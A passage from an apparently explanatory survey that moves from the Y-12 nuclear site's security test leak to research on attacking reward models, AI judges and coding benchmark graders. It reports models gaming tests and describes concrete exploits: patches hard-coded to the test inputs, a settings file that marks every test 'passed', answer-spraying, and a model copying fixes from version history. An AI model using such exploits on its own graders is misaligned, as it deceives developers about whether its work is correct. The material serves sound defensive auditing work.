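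Y-12 had been getting excellent ratings from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE that runs the weapons sites. NNSA based the ratings on quarterly reports, which relied on the contractors' self-assessments. A separate DOE review in May 2012 had found a high probability that the site's systems would detect intruders. The inspector general did not dispute this finding, but pointed out that the review had covered only the alarm system. The break-in arguably confirmed the finding, since the alarms worked. The mistake was to treat a measure of detection as evidence that the guards would stop an intruder.

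Tests of the security equipment had the same weakness. Officials checked only whether a device was sending a "feed" and did not test its other features. One feature that would probably have revealed the protesters as soon as they entered the security zone wasn't working, and nobody knew for how long. A camera covering the area had been broken for about six months. These failures could mislead people about the site's security even if nobody cheated. The inspectors did not connect them to the mock battles of 2003.

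After the break-in, DOE sent its own inspectors to examine the guards, partly through a written test. At about 11 p.m. on 29 August, an inspector found a copy of the next day's test, including the answers, in the patrol vehicle of the guard official escorting him.

The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials at the Y-12* (2012) traces how a security test reached the guards who were due to take it. DOE's inspection office had emailed the test to B&W, the company that operated the site, to ask whether the questions suited Y-12. B&W forwarded it to a manager at the guard contractor, WSI-Oak Ridge, who sent it to two officers. One of them mentioned it at a daily meeting and emailed it to the shift captains, and it then spread down the ranks.

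The emails show how the questions were passed along, but not why. Everyone at WSI-Oak Ridge denied any intent to cheat, and supervisors said they had treated the questions as a training aid. The DOE Office of Inspector General had no direct evidence to contradict these accounts but found them hard to believe, because the first page was clearly marked as a test. The officer who emailed the captains had also warned that it would not be a good idea for a guard "to have these in hand during an audit". A copy of the email that WSI-Oak Ridge later gave B&W lacked those words. The officer claimed to have edited the message, thought better of it and printed the wrong version by mistake. WSI-Oak Ridge dismissed the officer, but the inspector general could not determine whether the altered copy was an error or a cover-up.

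After the test leaked, DOE's inspectors rewrote it. NNSA blamed the leak on a contractor official who had abused the government's trust. The inspector general thought the government shared the blame. The federal security official at Y-12 did not consider it his job to comment on the questions, which left a contractor to review a test of its own performance. DOE's inspection office responded by using emails that recipients couldn't forward, and in at least one case its staff went through the test questions with reviewers in person.

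The inspector had found the leak by chance. A senior B&W official also told the inspector general's staff that he had shared inspection materials with guard managers in the same way at another high-security site. Two government officials told the Center for Public Integrity that the other site was Pantex in Texas, the main US factory for assembling and dismantling nuclear weapons. When the Center published its article in November 2012, nobody had audited the guard force at Pantex.

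## Attacks on reward models and AI judges before training

The site manager at Y-12 could distrust a good result because a computer had predicted a bad one. Developers need a similar independent check on a reward model, because the policy's score can keep rising during training after its answers have stopped improving. They could ask people to rate answers throughout the run, but they would need a great many ratings to measure small changes in quality.

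### A trusted model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided that cost by treating one large reward model's scores as the truth. This "gold" model judged 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on 90% of its judgments, as a company would with people's judgments. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller models, the proxy, and tracked both scores. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose to a peak and then fell.

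The simplest way to optimise against a proxy is best-of-$n$, in which the language model writes $n$ answers to each question and the proxy picks its favourite. In that case the gold score closely followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the chosen answers and what the language model would normally write (the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ). The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The gold score starts at zero, peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the answer the proxy scores highest is no better than one picked at random. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, with $\log d$ in place of the second $d$. Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-$n$ formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers per question, then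 used it to predict the results for up to 60,000. The predictions matched the results well. Proxies did better when they were larger or trained on more comparisons, and those trained on fewer than about 2,000 learned almost nothing.

The gold model only stood in for human judges, though, and it had the same basic design as the proxies. Gao and colleagues warn that their results might not carry over to real settings because reward models are substantially correlated with one another. For example, if the gold model and the proxy both overrate long answers, the gold score will keep rising even after the answers become too long for human readers. The researchers also thought their GPT-3 series language models were too weak to actively manipulate a proxy, so the formula may fail for stronger models.

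*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the same rise and fall appears in training methods that use no separate reward model, and that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no explicit law for its effect. A developer with 50,000 human comparisons therefore can't use the 2022 results to determine how long it is safe to train.

### Training a model to attack the scorer

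*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) presents Adv-RM, a method for finding exploits before the main training starts. Adv-RM trains a language model to attack a target reward model, $R_1$, by producing answers that $R_1$ scores highly and a second reward model, $R_2$, scores poorly. When the scores conflict like this, at least one model is wrong, and the method relies on it probably being the target.

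For each question $x$, an ordinary language model writes answers, and their average score from the target becomes a threshold $T(x)$. The attacker starts as a copy of an ordinary model. It writes an answer $y$ and receives the reward

$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ R_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An answer that doesn't beat the threshold receives a constant penalty $C$, large enough that it always ranks below one that does. Above the threshold, the attacker's reward rises with the target's score and falls with the comparison model's. Bukharin and colleagues tried 8, 10 and 12 for $\lambda$, the weight on the comparison model's score, so a low score from that model matters most.

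Suppose $\lambda$ is 10 and the threshold is 0. An answer that scores 2 from the target and −1 from the comparison model earns 2 + 10 = 12. An answer that scores 2 from both models earns 2 − 20 = −18. Reinforcement learning therefore pushes the attacker towards answers that the target scores high and the comparison model scores low.

Small disagreements between the two models are weak evidence about an answer's quality. The gap between the models had almost no correlation with quality among ordinary answers (−0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 among the attacker's answers. Bukharin and colleagues therefore kept an answer only if it beat the threshold and the models disagreed far more than usual.

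The researchers first tested Adv-RM with a gold model, as Gao and colleagues had done. The target and the comparison model were trained on the same verdicts from the gold model and differed only in the random order of their training data. Under the stricter of two rules, an attack succeeded only if the target scored the answer above the ordinary model's average while the gold model placed it in about the bottom 5%. Adv-RM succeeded on all 128 test questions, with four attempts at each. Replacing words with synonyms and rewriting answers in styles such as Shakespearean English never succeeded under this rule. Training an ordinary policy for three times as long as was useful succeeded about 1% of the time.

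The weaker methods failed because they often didn't produce terrible answers. Synonyms and style changes alter an answer only slightly, so they rarely turn a good answer into a terrible one. The overtrained policy often still wrote good answers, but with odd habits such as too much formatting.

Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three leading reward models of the time. They counted an attack as successful if the reward model preferred the attacker's answer but a judge preferred the alternative. The table gives the success rate according to each judge.

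| Target | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The paper's summary figure of "over 80%" is roughly right, although human raters scored only about 50 attacks on each model. The exploits were crude. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the question, Llama-Nemotron gave them to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the largest model gave them to answers without punctuation. Exploits for one model mostly failed on the others, so a developer can't learn much about its own reward model by attacking someone else's.

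The 24% also shows that the number of attacks counted as successful can depend on the judge. A team that used only Llama 405B as its judge would have concluded that Llama-Nemotron resisted most attacks, although people thought it had failed 83% of the time. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the same bad answers may fool AI judges too.

### Two rounds, then a clean result

The attacks can also serve as training data. Bukharin and colleagues paired about 1,000 attack answers with better answers from the ordinary model, labelled the attack answers as the worse ones, and added the pairs to the original human comparisons. They then trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it again. They repaired only their own 8-billion-parameter model, not the three leading models.

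A policy trained against the repaired model stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many steps as one trained against a conventional reward model. (The paper's introduction gives only the higher figure.) In the gold-model test, the policy's best performance improved only a little, so the main benefit was that training went wrong later or less badly. The process took 672 hours of processor time instead of 224.

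This is good evidence that attacking a reward model before training can help, but the judges were AI models. One was the Llama-Nemotron reward model, which Adv-RM had fooled in the earlier test, and another was Llama 405B, which had missed most of those attacks. The judges may therefore have missed some reward hacking.

Bukharin and colleagues stopped after two rounds because their attack no longer worked. As with a returning tester, the flaws may be gone or the attacker may be unable to find those that remain. Adv-RM trains its attacker afresh against each new reward model, which tests more than replaying old exploits would. But it uses the same method each time, and its range of attacks seems to have been narrow. Adding many more than 1,000 attack examples made the resulting policies worse, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety in the examples.

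They also acknowledge that Adv-RM can miss a bad answer if both reward models give it a high score. The reward formula makes this worse by penalizing such answers, which earn −18 in the example above, so the attacker learns to avoid them. An ordinary policy is rewarded only for the target's score, so it can find the errors that the attacker learned to avoid. The longer training run is therefore better evidence that the repair worked than the failure of the third attack.

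### Bringing in a different attacker

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested whether a reward model that has learned to resist one kind of attack also resists others. Three of their attacks started with an answer that the reward model had correctly scored below a better one, then edited it step by step until it scored higher than the better answer. One of these attacks added typing errors and shuffled words, another swapped words chosen using the reward model's weights, and the third made plausible word swaps suggested by a separate language model. A fourth attack inserted an unrelated sentence into a good answer and succeeded if the score went up.

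The table shows how often each attack succeeded against small reward models with different training.

| Trained to resist | Typing errors | Swaps using weights | Plausible swaps | Unrelated sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 95% | 99% | 2.3% |
| Typing errors | 67% | 88% | 96% | 1.8% |
| Swaps using weights | 74% | 68% | 97% | 2.0% |
| Unrelated sentences | 85% | 92% | 98% | 0.03% |
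| Several attacks at once | 63% | 65% | 97% | 0.03% |

Training against one attack sometimes gave some protection against another. Training against unrelated sentences, for instance, also helped a little against typing errors. But no training did much to stop the plausible swaps, which none of these models had been trained against. A developer who trained a reward model on the other attacks and tested it only with those would have seen a large improvement and missed an attack that still worked 97% of the time.

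The attacks succeeded so often partly because the attackers could try 256 versions of an answer at each of up to 512 steps, or about 131,000 versions in total. Tamber and colleagues show that reward models look misleadingly robust when attackers get fewer tries. The number of edits an attack needs is also informative, much like the work factor for a password. With the combined training, plausible swaps needed 83 edits on average instead of 49, so the attack took more work even though it still nearly always succeeded.

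Developers should therefore report the budget as part of the result. *ARES* (2026), a method for attacking and repairing a policy and its reward model together, ends each search after a set number of successes or a maximum number of attempts. If a search reaches the maximum, the developer can at least report how many attempts it made, which is easier to interpret than a report that the attack stopped working.

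*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives more hopeful evidence about unfamiliar attacks. The researchers trained a "Hacker" to exploit a fixed reward model and an "Auditor" to recognise the exploits from the reward model's internal activity. An Auditor trained on one kind of task helped suppress exploits on others. The attacks carried over too, since a Hacker that had learned to game programming tasks also flattered users more, although it was never rewarded for flattery. An Auditor may generalise better than a repaired reward model because it looks for signs of exploitation rather than particular bad answers, but it is still a learned model that a new attacker could try to fool.

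### Gibberish that beat GPT-5

Every attack of this kind needs a way to establish, independently of the target, that an answer is bad. Adv-RM relies on another reward model, which may share the target's mistakes. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by making sure that its attacker produces nonsense.

This black-box attack uses a language model as the attacker, which starts out writing normal sentences. A fixed table then replaces each word or word fragment with another, producing a jumble of code, punctuation and several languages. The target scores the jumble, and reinforcement learning trains the attacker to get higher scores.

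The main target had ranked first on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that tests whether reward models prefer the better answer. It gave GPT-5's answers an average of 17.5 points. One version of the attack averaged 43.8 points, and all 800 of its answers scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same question. Another version, which scrambled the text differently, outscored GPT-5 97.6% of the time.

The 800 strings of random gibberish scored −3.4 on average and never won. A developer who had run only this test could have used the 3/n rule to conclude that such inputs succeed less than about 0.4% of the time. That would have been right for random strings, but it wouldn't have applied to an attacker that learns from the scores. Even the trained attacker's strings mostly needed their full length to score well. In one version, the first 1,792 fragments scored about 7 points, and adding the last 256 raised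 the score to over 30.

The result shows that first place on a benchmark is poor evidence that a reward model can withstand optimisation. It doesn't show that a normal training run would end in gibberish, because the scrambling table gives the attacker access to strings that a policy would hardly ever write, and Zhang and colleagues switched off the usual penalty for drifting away from the original model. A developer could probably also filter out most such text before scoring it.

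### Making the reward model find its own mistakes

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, keep the text readable and need no other reward model. Their method, REFORM, relies on how an answer was produced to tell whether it is good or bad. To get bad answers, they train a language model on human comparisons with the winners and losers reversed. This model $\pi_{\text{bad}}$ writes an answer one fragment at a time. At each step it proposes its five likeliest fragments, and the method picks the fragment $t$ that maximises

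$$r(x, y_{<i}, t) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{bad}}(t \mid x, y_{<i})$$

where $y_{<i}$ is the answer so far and $r$ is the target's score. The log term keeps the text fluent. The result should be a bad answer that the target likes. To find good answers that the target dislikes, Pathmanathan and Huang start with a model trained on the normal comparisons and steer it towards low scores.

REFORM covers good answers that get low scores, an error that Adv-RM misses because it searches only for bad answers that get high scores. A policy trained with a reward model that makes this error learns to avoid those good answers.

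Pathmanathan and Huang made corrected examples from 5% of the original comparisons and retrained the reward model from scratch. The retrained model was, on average, more robust to padding, repetition and misspellings, but slightly less robust to odd capital letters. Its accuracy on normal answers fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on another. When they instead adjusted the existing reward model, which takes less computation, accuracy on the second dataset fell to about 52%, barely better than chance. A developer who patches a reward model therefore needs to check that it still works on ordinary answers.

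REFORM also assumes that its labels are correct. A model trained to write bad answers may sometimes write a good one, so Pathmanathan and Huang used AI judges to check its answers. They don't claim to find every failure. Letting the model choose among ten or more fragments instead of five exposed more failures but made the text less readable.

### Rewording questions with known answers

Testers can take pairs of answers from a benchmark that labels the better one, change the wording of both, and check whether the reward model still scores the better answer higher. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, designed 28 such changes by hand, including paraphrases, typos, extra quotation marks and the comment "bad" after every line of a program. Most of them should not change which answer ranks higher.

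One change exposed a flaw in the benchmark. In its maths questions, the right answer always appeared in a box, while the wrong one always followed a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the formats, a reward model's accuracy could fall from over 95% to 73%, apparently because it had been getting some questions right by recognising the box. The most accurate of the seven conventional reward models in the comparison also lost first place after 18 of the 28 changes.

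These tests need few resources and are easy to repeat, like the known attacks that security teams use to test their alarms. They are also limited in the same way, because the tester has to think of each change beforehand. Wu and colleagues expected attacks trained against a particular reward model to do more damage.

The difference also matters for repairs. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores. The 28 changes then lowered its accuracy on chat questions by 7.9 percentage points instead of 15.3, even though most of them were not paraphrases. Tamber and colleagues tried similar training, but their step-by-step attacks still succeeded 93% to 99% of the time, almost as often as before. The most likely explanation is that Wu and colleagues' changes don't adapt to the reward model, whereas Tamber and colleagues' attacks keep trying changes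 until one works. Paraphrase training seems useful against accidental changes in wording, but it is weak protection against a policy that learns from the reward model's scores.

### AI judges that approve empty answers

An AI judge reads an answer, often next to a reference solution, and writes a verdict. Attackers have found that some judges approve answers with no content. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic graders, including several on this problem. Zhao and colleagues submitted single symbols or stock phrases that introduce a solution. Llama-3-70B wrongly approved them 81% of the time on average, and OpenAI's o1 did so 6% of the time. Both models are old now, but larger judges weren't reliably safer.

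These failures are unusually clear because anyone can see that an empty answer is wrong without a gold model. They can also ruin a training run. In Zhao and colleagues' case, 94% of the policy's outputs became the same stock phrase. Li, Wu and Liu trained a policy on maths problems with a judge that could answer only yes or no, and five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty outputs within about 170 steps.

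Li and colleagues then searched for short strings that fooled the judge and trained it to reject them. The average number of wrong approvals in a training run fell from 655 to 42, and the repair prevented all eight of the collapses that wrong approvals had caused on two sets of problems. But a new search against the repaired judges found strings that fooled them between 8.75% and 31% of the time. The repair was worth making, but testing the judges only on the old strings would have made them look much safer than they were.

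Zhao and colleagues tried a broader repair by training a judge on answers that were cut off early and labelled as wrong. This reduced wrong approvals of their symbols and phrases to 0.1%, but they didn't test the judge in a training run. That test matters because Gupta and Joshi also describe a model for scoring individual reasoning steps that resisted attacks based on its weights but was still exploited through reward hacking in training.

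Developers can also have several judges vote, which works well if the judges make different mistakes. But Kohli found that nine leading AI judges were worth only about two independent votes, so adding eight judges to the first may be equivalent to adding just one independent judge.

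## Audits of graders and training environments

A faulty program that passes its tests looks like a success, unlike an empty answer. To find out whether the program works, an auditor has to compare it with something, usually a reference solution, a known correct answer to the same task.

Most published audits of this kind concern coding tasks, and several use SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. Each task gives the model a real bug report and the project's code from before the fix. The model writes a patch (a set of changes to the code) and succeeds if the patched program passes the task's tests. The reference solution is the patch that the project's developers wrote. AI developers also build training environments from tasks like these, using the test result as the reward.

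### Wrong patches that pass the tests

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had Claude Sonnet 4 attack 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The model saw the bug report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference solution, which it was told not to submit. For each task, it could propose up to three patches meant to pass the tests without solving the problem. Of the 127 patches that Rajan ran, 25 passed, covering 14 tasks.

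A pass alone doesn't show that a patch is wrong, so Rajan compared the 25 passing patches with the reference. A program first removed patches that matched it apart from spacing, comments and similar trivia. For the rest, another AI model wrote a script that called the changed code with 6 to 12 inputs, and Rajan ran it on both versions. A patch counted as an exploit if its results differed from the reference's on any input. On three of the 14 tasks, the attacker had passed only by submitting the correct fix, which left 11 exploitable tasks out of 49, or 22.4%.

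Some of the exploits closely resemble the one-line leap-year program. One patch checked which function had called it and behaved correctly only for two functions in the test file. Another should have passed on whatever binary data it received, but always returned the word "memoryview". Other patches differed from the reference only on inputs that the bug report doesn't mention, where a different result may be acceptable. The rate falls to 8.2% if we count only patches that differ from the reference on a case in the bug report.

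Rajan then gave the same instructions to a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, three times. It exploited 28, 29 and 28 of the 49 tasks, an average of 57.8%. The tests hadn't changed, so the exploit rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests, and Rajan recommends that auditors name the attacker and repeat the runs. Neither model's figure is an estimate for the whole benchmark, because the tasks came from the start of the dataset and belonged to only two of its 12 projects.

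### When the exploit is the correct answer

In normal training, the policy doesn't see part of the reference solution. When Rajan withheld that part from Sonnet 5.5, the share of exploitable tasks fell to 32.0%, again averaged over three runs. False alarms became much more common. Of the 91 patches that passed, 28 (31%) were the correct fix, compared with 6 of 141 (4%) when the attacker had seen what to avoid. The attacker labelled one of its supposed exploits the "minimal true fix".

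This happens because many repairs are small. If a bug needs one new line, the shortest patch that passes the tests may well be that line. An auditor who counted every pass as an exploit would then fault the tests for accepting a correct fix.

The attacker may also have remembered some fixes from its training. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), GPT-5.2 reproduced the fix for a login problem after seeing only the task's number and a short hint. The same task was one of the three false alarms in Rajan's first audit, although that attacker could see an excerpt of the fix and didn't need to remember anything.

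Rajan also looked in the published results of 134 AI systems for outside evidence that weak tests inflate scores. The systems' pass rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on the 28 tasks that Sonnet 5.5 had exploited in its first run than on other tasks of the same difficulty. But those 28 were among only 32 tasks, out of 49, that Sonnet 5.5 had managed to pass by any means, so the comparison was mostly between tasks it could pass and tasks it couldn't. When the 28 were compared with other tasks it could pass, the difference could easily have been chance. Combining all three runs left a modest but statistically significant effect.

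### Patches that a model had already learned from

Wrong work can pass a grader even without an attacker. Rajan examined SWE-smith, a public dataset that includes 5,016 recorded attempts at coding tasks. Its creators kept each attempt because its patch passed the tests, then trained an open model, SWE-agent-LM-32B, to imitate these attempts.

Rajan ran 873 of these patches alongside the reference solutions. About 61% behaved differently from the reference on some input, and 19.4% did so on a case that the bug report described. An AI reviewer read the evidence for this last group and judged that 60 patches, or 6.9% of the 873, were wrong fixes. It judged 18 others unclear and 91 harmless, for example because only the order or formatting of the output differed. A second model agreed on 56 of the 60 but called another 32 wrong. The rate of wrong fixes is therefore 10.5% if one model's verdict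 is enough and 6.4% if both must agree. No person checked the verdicts, and the sample left out patches that were identical to the reference.

One of the wrong patches skipped the exact item the test checked. Another detected the test's supposedly random numbers and looked up the answers in a table it had written. A third removed security checks from a login service. In 15 of the harmless cases, the patch followed the bug report more closely than the reference did, so a difference from the reference can also mean the reference is faulty.

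The same procedure gave 5.4% for a second public training set, R2E-Gym, and a similar one gave 2.3% for a sample of Nvidia's Open-SWE-Traces. These rates are much lower than those for deliberate attacks, as expected when the model is mostly trying to do the task. They still mean that the tests rewarded some wrong patches, but they don't show whether this makes the trained model worse.

### Running the tests instead of asking a judge

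The obvious repair is to add a test that the exploit fails and the reference solution passes. Rajan had Sonnet 4 write tests for this purpose, and 65 of the 105 that gave a clear result (61.9%) rejected the reference solution. One used a wrong import, and another required a function to do the opposite of what was documented. Adding these tests without checking them would have made the grader reject correct work.

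An AI judge decided whether each test would block its exploit. Rajan could check 61 of the judge's positive verdicts by running the test on both the reference patch and the exploit patch, and 30 were wrong. In 14 cases the test rejected the reference, and in 16 it accepted both patches. When Rajan first discarded every test that the reference failed, the judge did better but was still wrong on 16 of 42. In the run without this filter, the judge reported seven of eight exploitable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

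The first version of Rajan's paper, from June 2026, relied on the judge. It reported that 28.6% of the tasks were exploitable and that nine of 11 were repaired. The November revision corrected both results, but the survey by Gupta and Joshi gives 28.5%, apparently from the first version. Running the patches also exposed two errors in the audit software. Some repair runs had written tests against the wrong exploits because another program had replaced the file that listed them. A checking script had dropped any part of a patch that didn't fit and run the tests on the rest without a warning.

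Rajan now counts a repair only if someone has run the new test and the reference solution passes while the wrong patch fails. By this rule, 290 of the 324 wrong patches Rajan has identified in the SWE-smith data have a working test. Each test blocks a known wrong patch, but other wrong patches may still pass.

Execution can prove that two programs give different results, but it can't determine whether the task required the reference's result. In Rajan's check of the training data, an AI model again made that judgment. The 19.4% measures what the programs did, while the 6.9% also depends on how the model interpreted the bug reports.

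### Attacks on the scoring software

Rajan's attackers mostly wrote bad patches and let the tests run normally. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, attacked the software around the tests as well. Their tool, BenchJack, directs a coding model to work out how a benchmark calculates its scores, search for eight kinds of flaw, and write a program that gets a high score without solving the tasks. These programs got nearly perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks the team audited.

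A nine-line exploit changed every test result in SWE-bench Verified to "passed". The tests ran in the same environment as the model's patch, and the exploit added a settings file that the testing program loaded automatically. Many tasks in WebArena, a benchmark for web browsing, accepted any answer that contained the right word or number, so an agent could submit every number from 0 to 999, followed by "yes no true false". NetArena's public code repository contained all 5,000 questions from one part of the benchmark, along with their answers.

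Models sometimes find such shortcuts without an auditor's help. Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model that got about a quarter of its correct SWE-bench answers by copying the fix from the project's version history.

BenchJack also reported 219 separate flaws, but the evidence for many of these is weaker than for the exploits. The coding model recorded flaws from its scan as "not yet verified", and only the exploits had to work. Some flaws, such as unnecessary internet access, may be harmless on their own. Most flaws affect either a single task or the whole benchmark, and one settings file that exposes all 500 tasks matters more than dozens of flaws that each affect one task. The total is therefore a poor measure of how easy a benchmark is to cheat.

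To keep the exploits realistic, Wang and colleagues required BenchJack to start the benchmark in the official way, leave its code unchanged beforehand, and use only information and actions available to a model during the test. They also recommend submitting an empty response to every task, which takes much less work than a BenchJack audit. Any task that gives points for an empty response has a flaw. Patches stopped almost all the original exploits, but in a second BenchJack audit, the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks.

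### Fuzzing a grader before training

Developers can also test a grader by generating wrong answers automatically, much as fuzzers do with other software. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) does this for graders of arithmetic, short programs and commands to software tools. The fuzzer constructs each answer to be right or wrong in a known way, so nobody has to judge it afterwards.

Ray deliberately put common bugs into the graders, such as accepting the first number anywhere in an answer. The faulty graders accepted 83% of the wrong arithmetic answers, 87% of the wrong commands and 56% of the wrong programs, while stricter versions accepted none. These rates mainly reflect the bugs Ray planted and the answers Ray designed to trigger them. The effects of single repairs are more useful to a developer. For example, requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced the share of wrong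 arithmetic answers accepted from 83% to 23%. Ray also found that, in every trial, a search using only the scores found an exploit for arithmetic or tool commands within four tries, although it chose from a fixed set of answer templates.

The results for existing software were harder to interpret. Math-verify, a popular mathematics checker, accepted 10 of the 60 answers that Ray had labelled wrong. All ten mentioned the correct number in a sentence but did not mark it as the final answer, so whether accepting them was a mistake depends on what the task required. Another checker accepted none of the 60, but it could read only 76% of all the test answers, while math-verify could read 90%.

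A third program accepted none of 80 bad tool commands, but only because it had failed to read any of them. It might have rejected good commands in the same format for the same reason. Ray therefore recommends reporting a grader's rate of wrong acceptances together with the share of answers it accepts and the share it can read.

### Why the rates can't be ranked

In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected recent models' passing attempts at coding benchmarks and looked for mistakes that the tests had missed, rather than attacking the graders. For each attempt, an AI auditor wrote new tests based on the task's instructions. An attempt counted as wrong if it failed a new test that the reference solution passed and a second AI agent agreed that the instructions required the tested behaviour. In one case, a model that had to make a compressed file smaller cut off the end, so the result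 was no longer a valid compressed file.

By this standard, 1,545 of 4,487 passing attempts (34.4%) were wrong. On SWE-bench Verified the rate was only 7.6%, far below the other figures for the same benchmark:

| Audit | What it counted | Who wrote the patches | How it confirmed them | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Tasks | BenchJack, which could alter the test results | Ran the exploit and read the score | Nearly 100% |
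| Rajan | Tasks | Sonnet 5.5, with part of the reference | Compared behaviour with the reference | 57.8% |
| Rajan | Tasks | Sonnet 5.5, without the reference | Compared behaviour with the reference | 32.0% |
| Rajan | Tasks | Sonnet 4, with part of the reference | Compared behaviour with the reference | 22.4% |
| Yao and colleagues | Passing attempts | GPT-5.6, trying to solve the tasks | New tests and an AI review | 7.6% |

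All five could be correct at once. A task counts as exploitable if a single wrong patch passes, even if ordinary models almost never write one. A leaderboard reader would want to know how many of its passes were wrong. A developer about to train against the tests should worry more about what a persistent attacker can find, because the policy may eventually find it too.

How auditors confirm errors can matter just as much. DeepSWE is a newer coding benchmark whose creators wrote the tests from scratch to avoid weak ones. Yao and colleagues judged 43.5% of its passing attempts wrong, while Rajan confirmed only 0.9% as wrong. Much of the gap probably comes from how they decided an attempt was wrong, though the two audits also covered different models and attempts, and Rajan left out tasks with known flaws.

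Of the 1,344 passing patches that Rajan examined, 542 (40%) behaved differently from the reference on a requirement stated in the instructions. Two AI reviewers both considered 47 of those 542 wrong, which is 3.5% of all the patches. A stricter AI review confirmed 12 of the 47 as wrong and was inconclusive on another 15. An auditor who stopped after the first step would have reported 40%, close to the result of Yao and colleagues.

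Yao and colleagues also tried a method that required less work, in which they ran the tests written for a few attempts on all the others without a new review. The share of DeepSWE attempts that failed rose from 43.5% to 64.0%, but only about half of these failures matched the results of the careful audit. The disagreements came mainly from unclear instructions. For DeepSWE, the true share of wrong passes is probably higher than 0.9%, which Rajan calls a lower bound, but the two audits don't provide enough evidence for a much more precise estimate.

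### Graders that reject correct work

Auditors also need to look for correct work that a grader rejects, because a grader that failed every answer would have no exploits but would be useless. OpenAI reviewed 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers looked at each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions.

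In one task, the tests imported a function called "get_annotation", which the bug report never mentioned, so a correct repair that used any other name failed. In another, the tests covered three bugs, although the report described only one. OpenAI chose the audited tasks because models struggled with them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But it amounts to about 82 flawed tasks, or at least about 16% of the benchmark's 500.

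OpenAI then recommended a different benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review by AI agents and a researcher found 27.4% of its 731 tasks broken, while a separate review by engineers found 34.1%. Both totals include tasks with tests that are too strict and tasks with tests that are too lenient. Lenient tests were the main problem in 4.1% of all tasks in the first review and 9.4% in the engineers' review. Another audit of the full set, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15% to 24% of tasks are unsolvable.

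The benchmark's maintainers have since spent 404 hours repairing or retiring 480 of the tasks. Rajan sampled 100 tasks from the new version and had an attacker try each one once with access to the tests and once without. The attacker still found exploits for 23 of them. For example, one patch used a table of the 16 queries in the tests instead of a general program for rewriting search queries.

Graders that compare a final answer with a reference tend more towards rejecting correct work. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of 226,000 rejected answers in which 38.5% were correct, usually written in a different notation, format or language. In another audit, four versions of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers mathematically identical to the reference. A developer could change these rates considerably by choosing different settings.

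AI auditors can find some of these problems by comparing a task's instructions, reference solution and grader. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data analysis tasks, and the benchmark's creators confirmed all of them. One task asked for chemical structures in a standard notation, but the grader searched the answer for drug names, so an answer that followed the instructions could not pass.

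Tu and colleagues also tested AI auditors on 50 biology tasks in which experts had already corrected 24 problems. The best of five models found 13 of these and, as with human testers, the group found more, with 20 between them at a total cost of under $15. All five also noticed that one reference solution silently left out two samples, which the experts had not flagged. But the models produced 383 findings, including duplicates, and the researchers say that experts still have to review them.

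Developers can look for wrongly failed and wrongly passed attempts during training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes AI judges that examine tasks on which every attempt failed, to check whether the grader or the instructions are at fault. Other judges examine suspicious successes for gaps in the tests. The developers also look for nearly identical patches that received different grades, which can signal a grading error even when nobody knows the correct answer.

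### Science tasks that withstood attack

Terminal-Bench-Science requires models to produce scientific results such as fitted parameters, reconstructed maps and proofs. Rajan had an AI red team attack its graders, with one attempt of up to an hour per task. The red team had to work out how each grader operated and try at least three kinds of attack, but it wasn't allowed to read the tests or interfere with the grading. Its attacks failed on all 61 tasks it finished.

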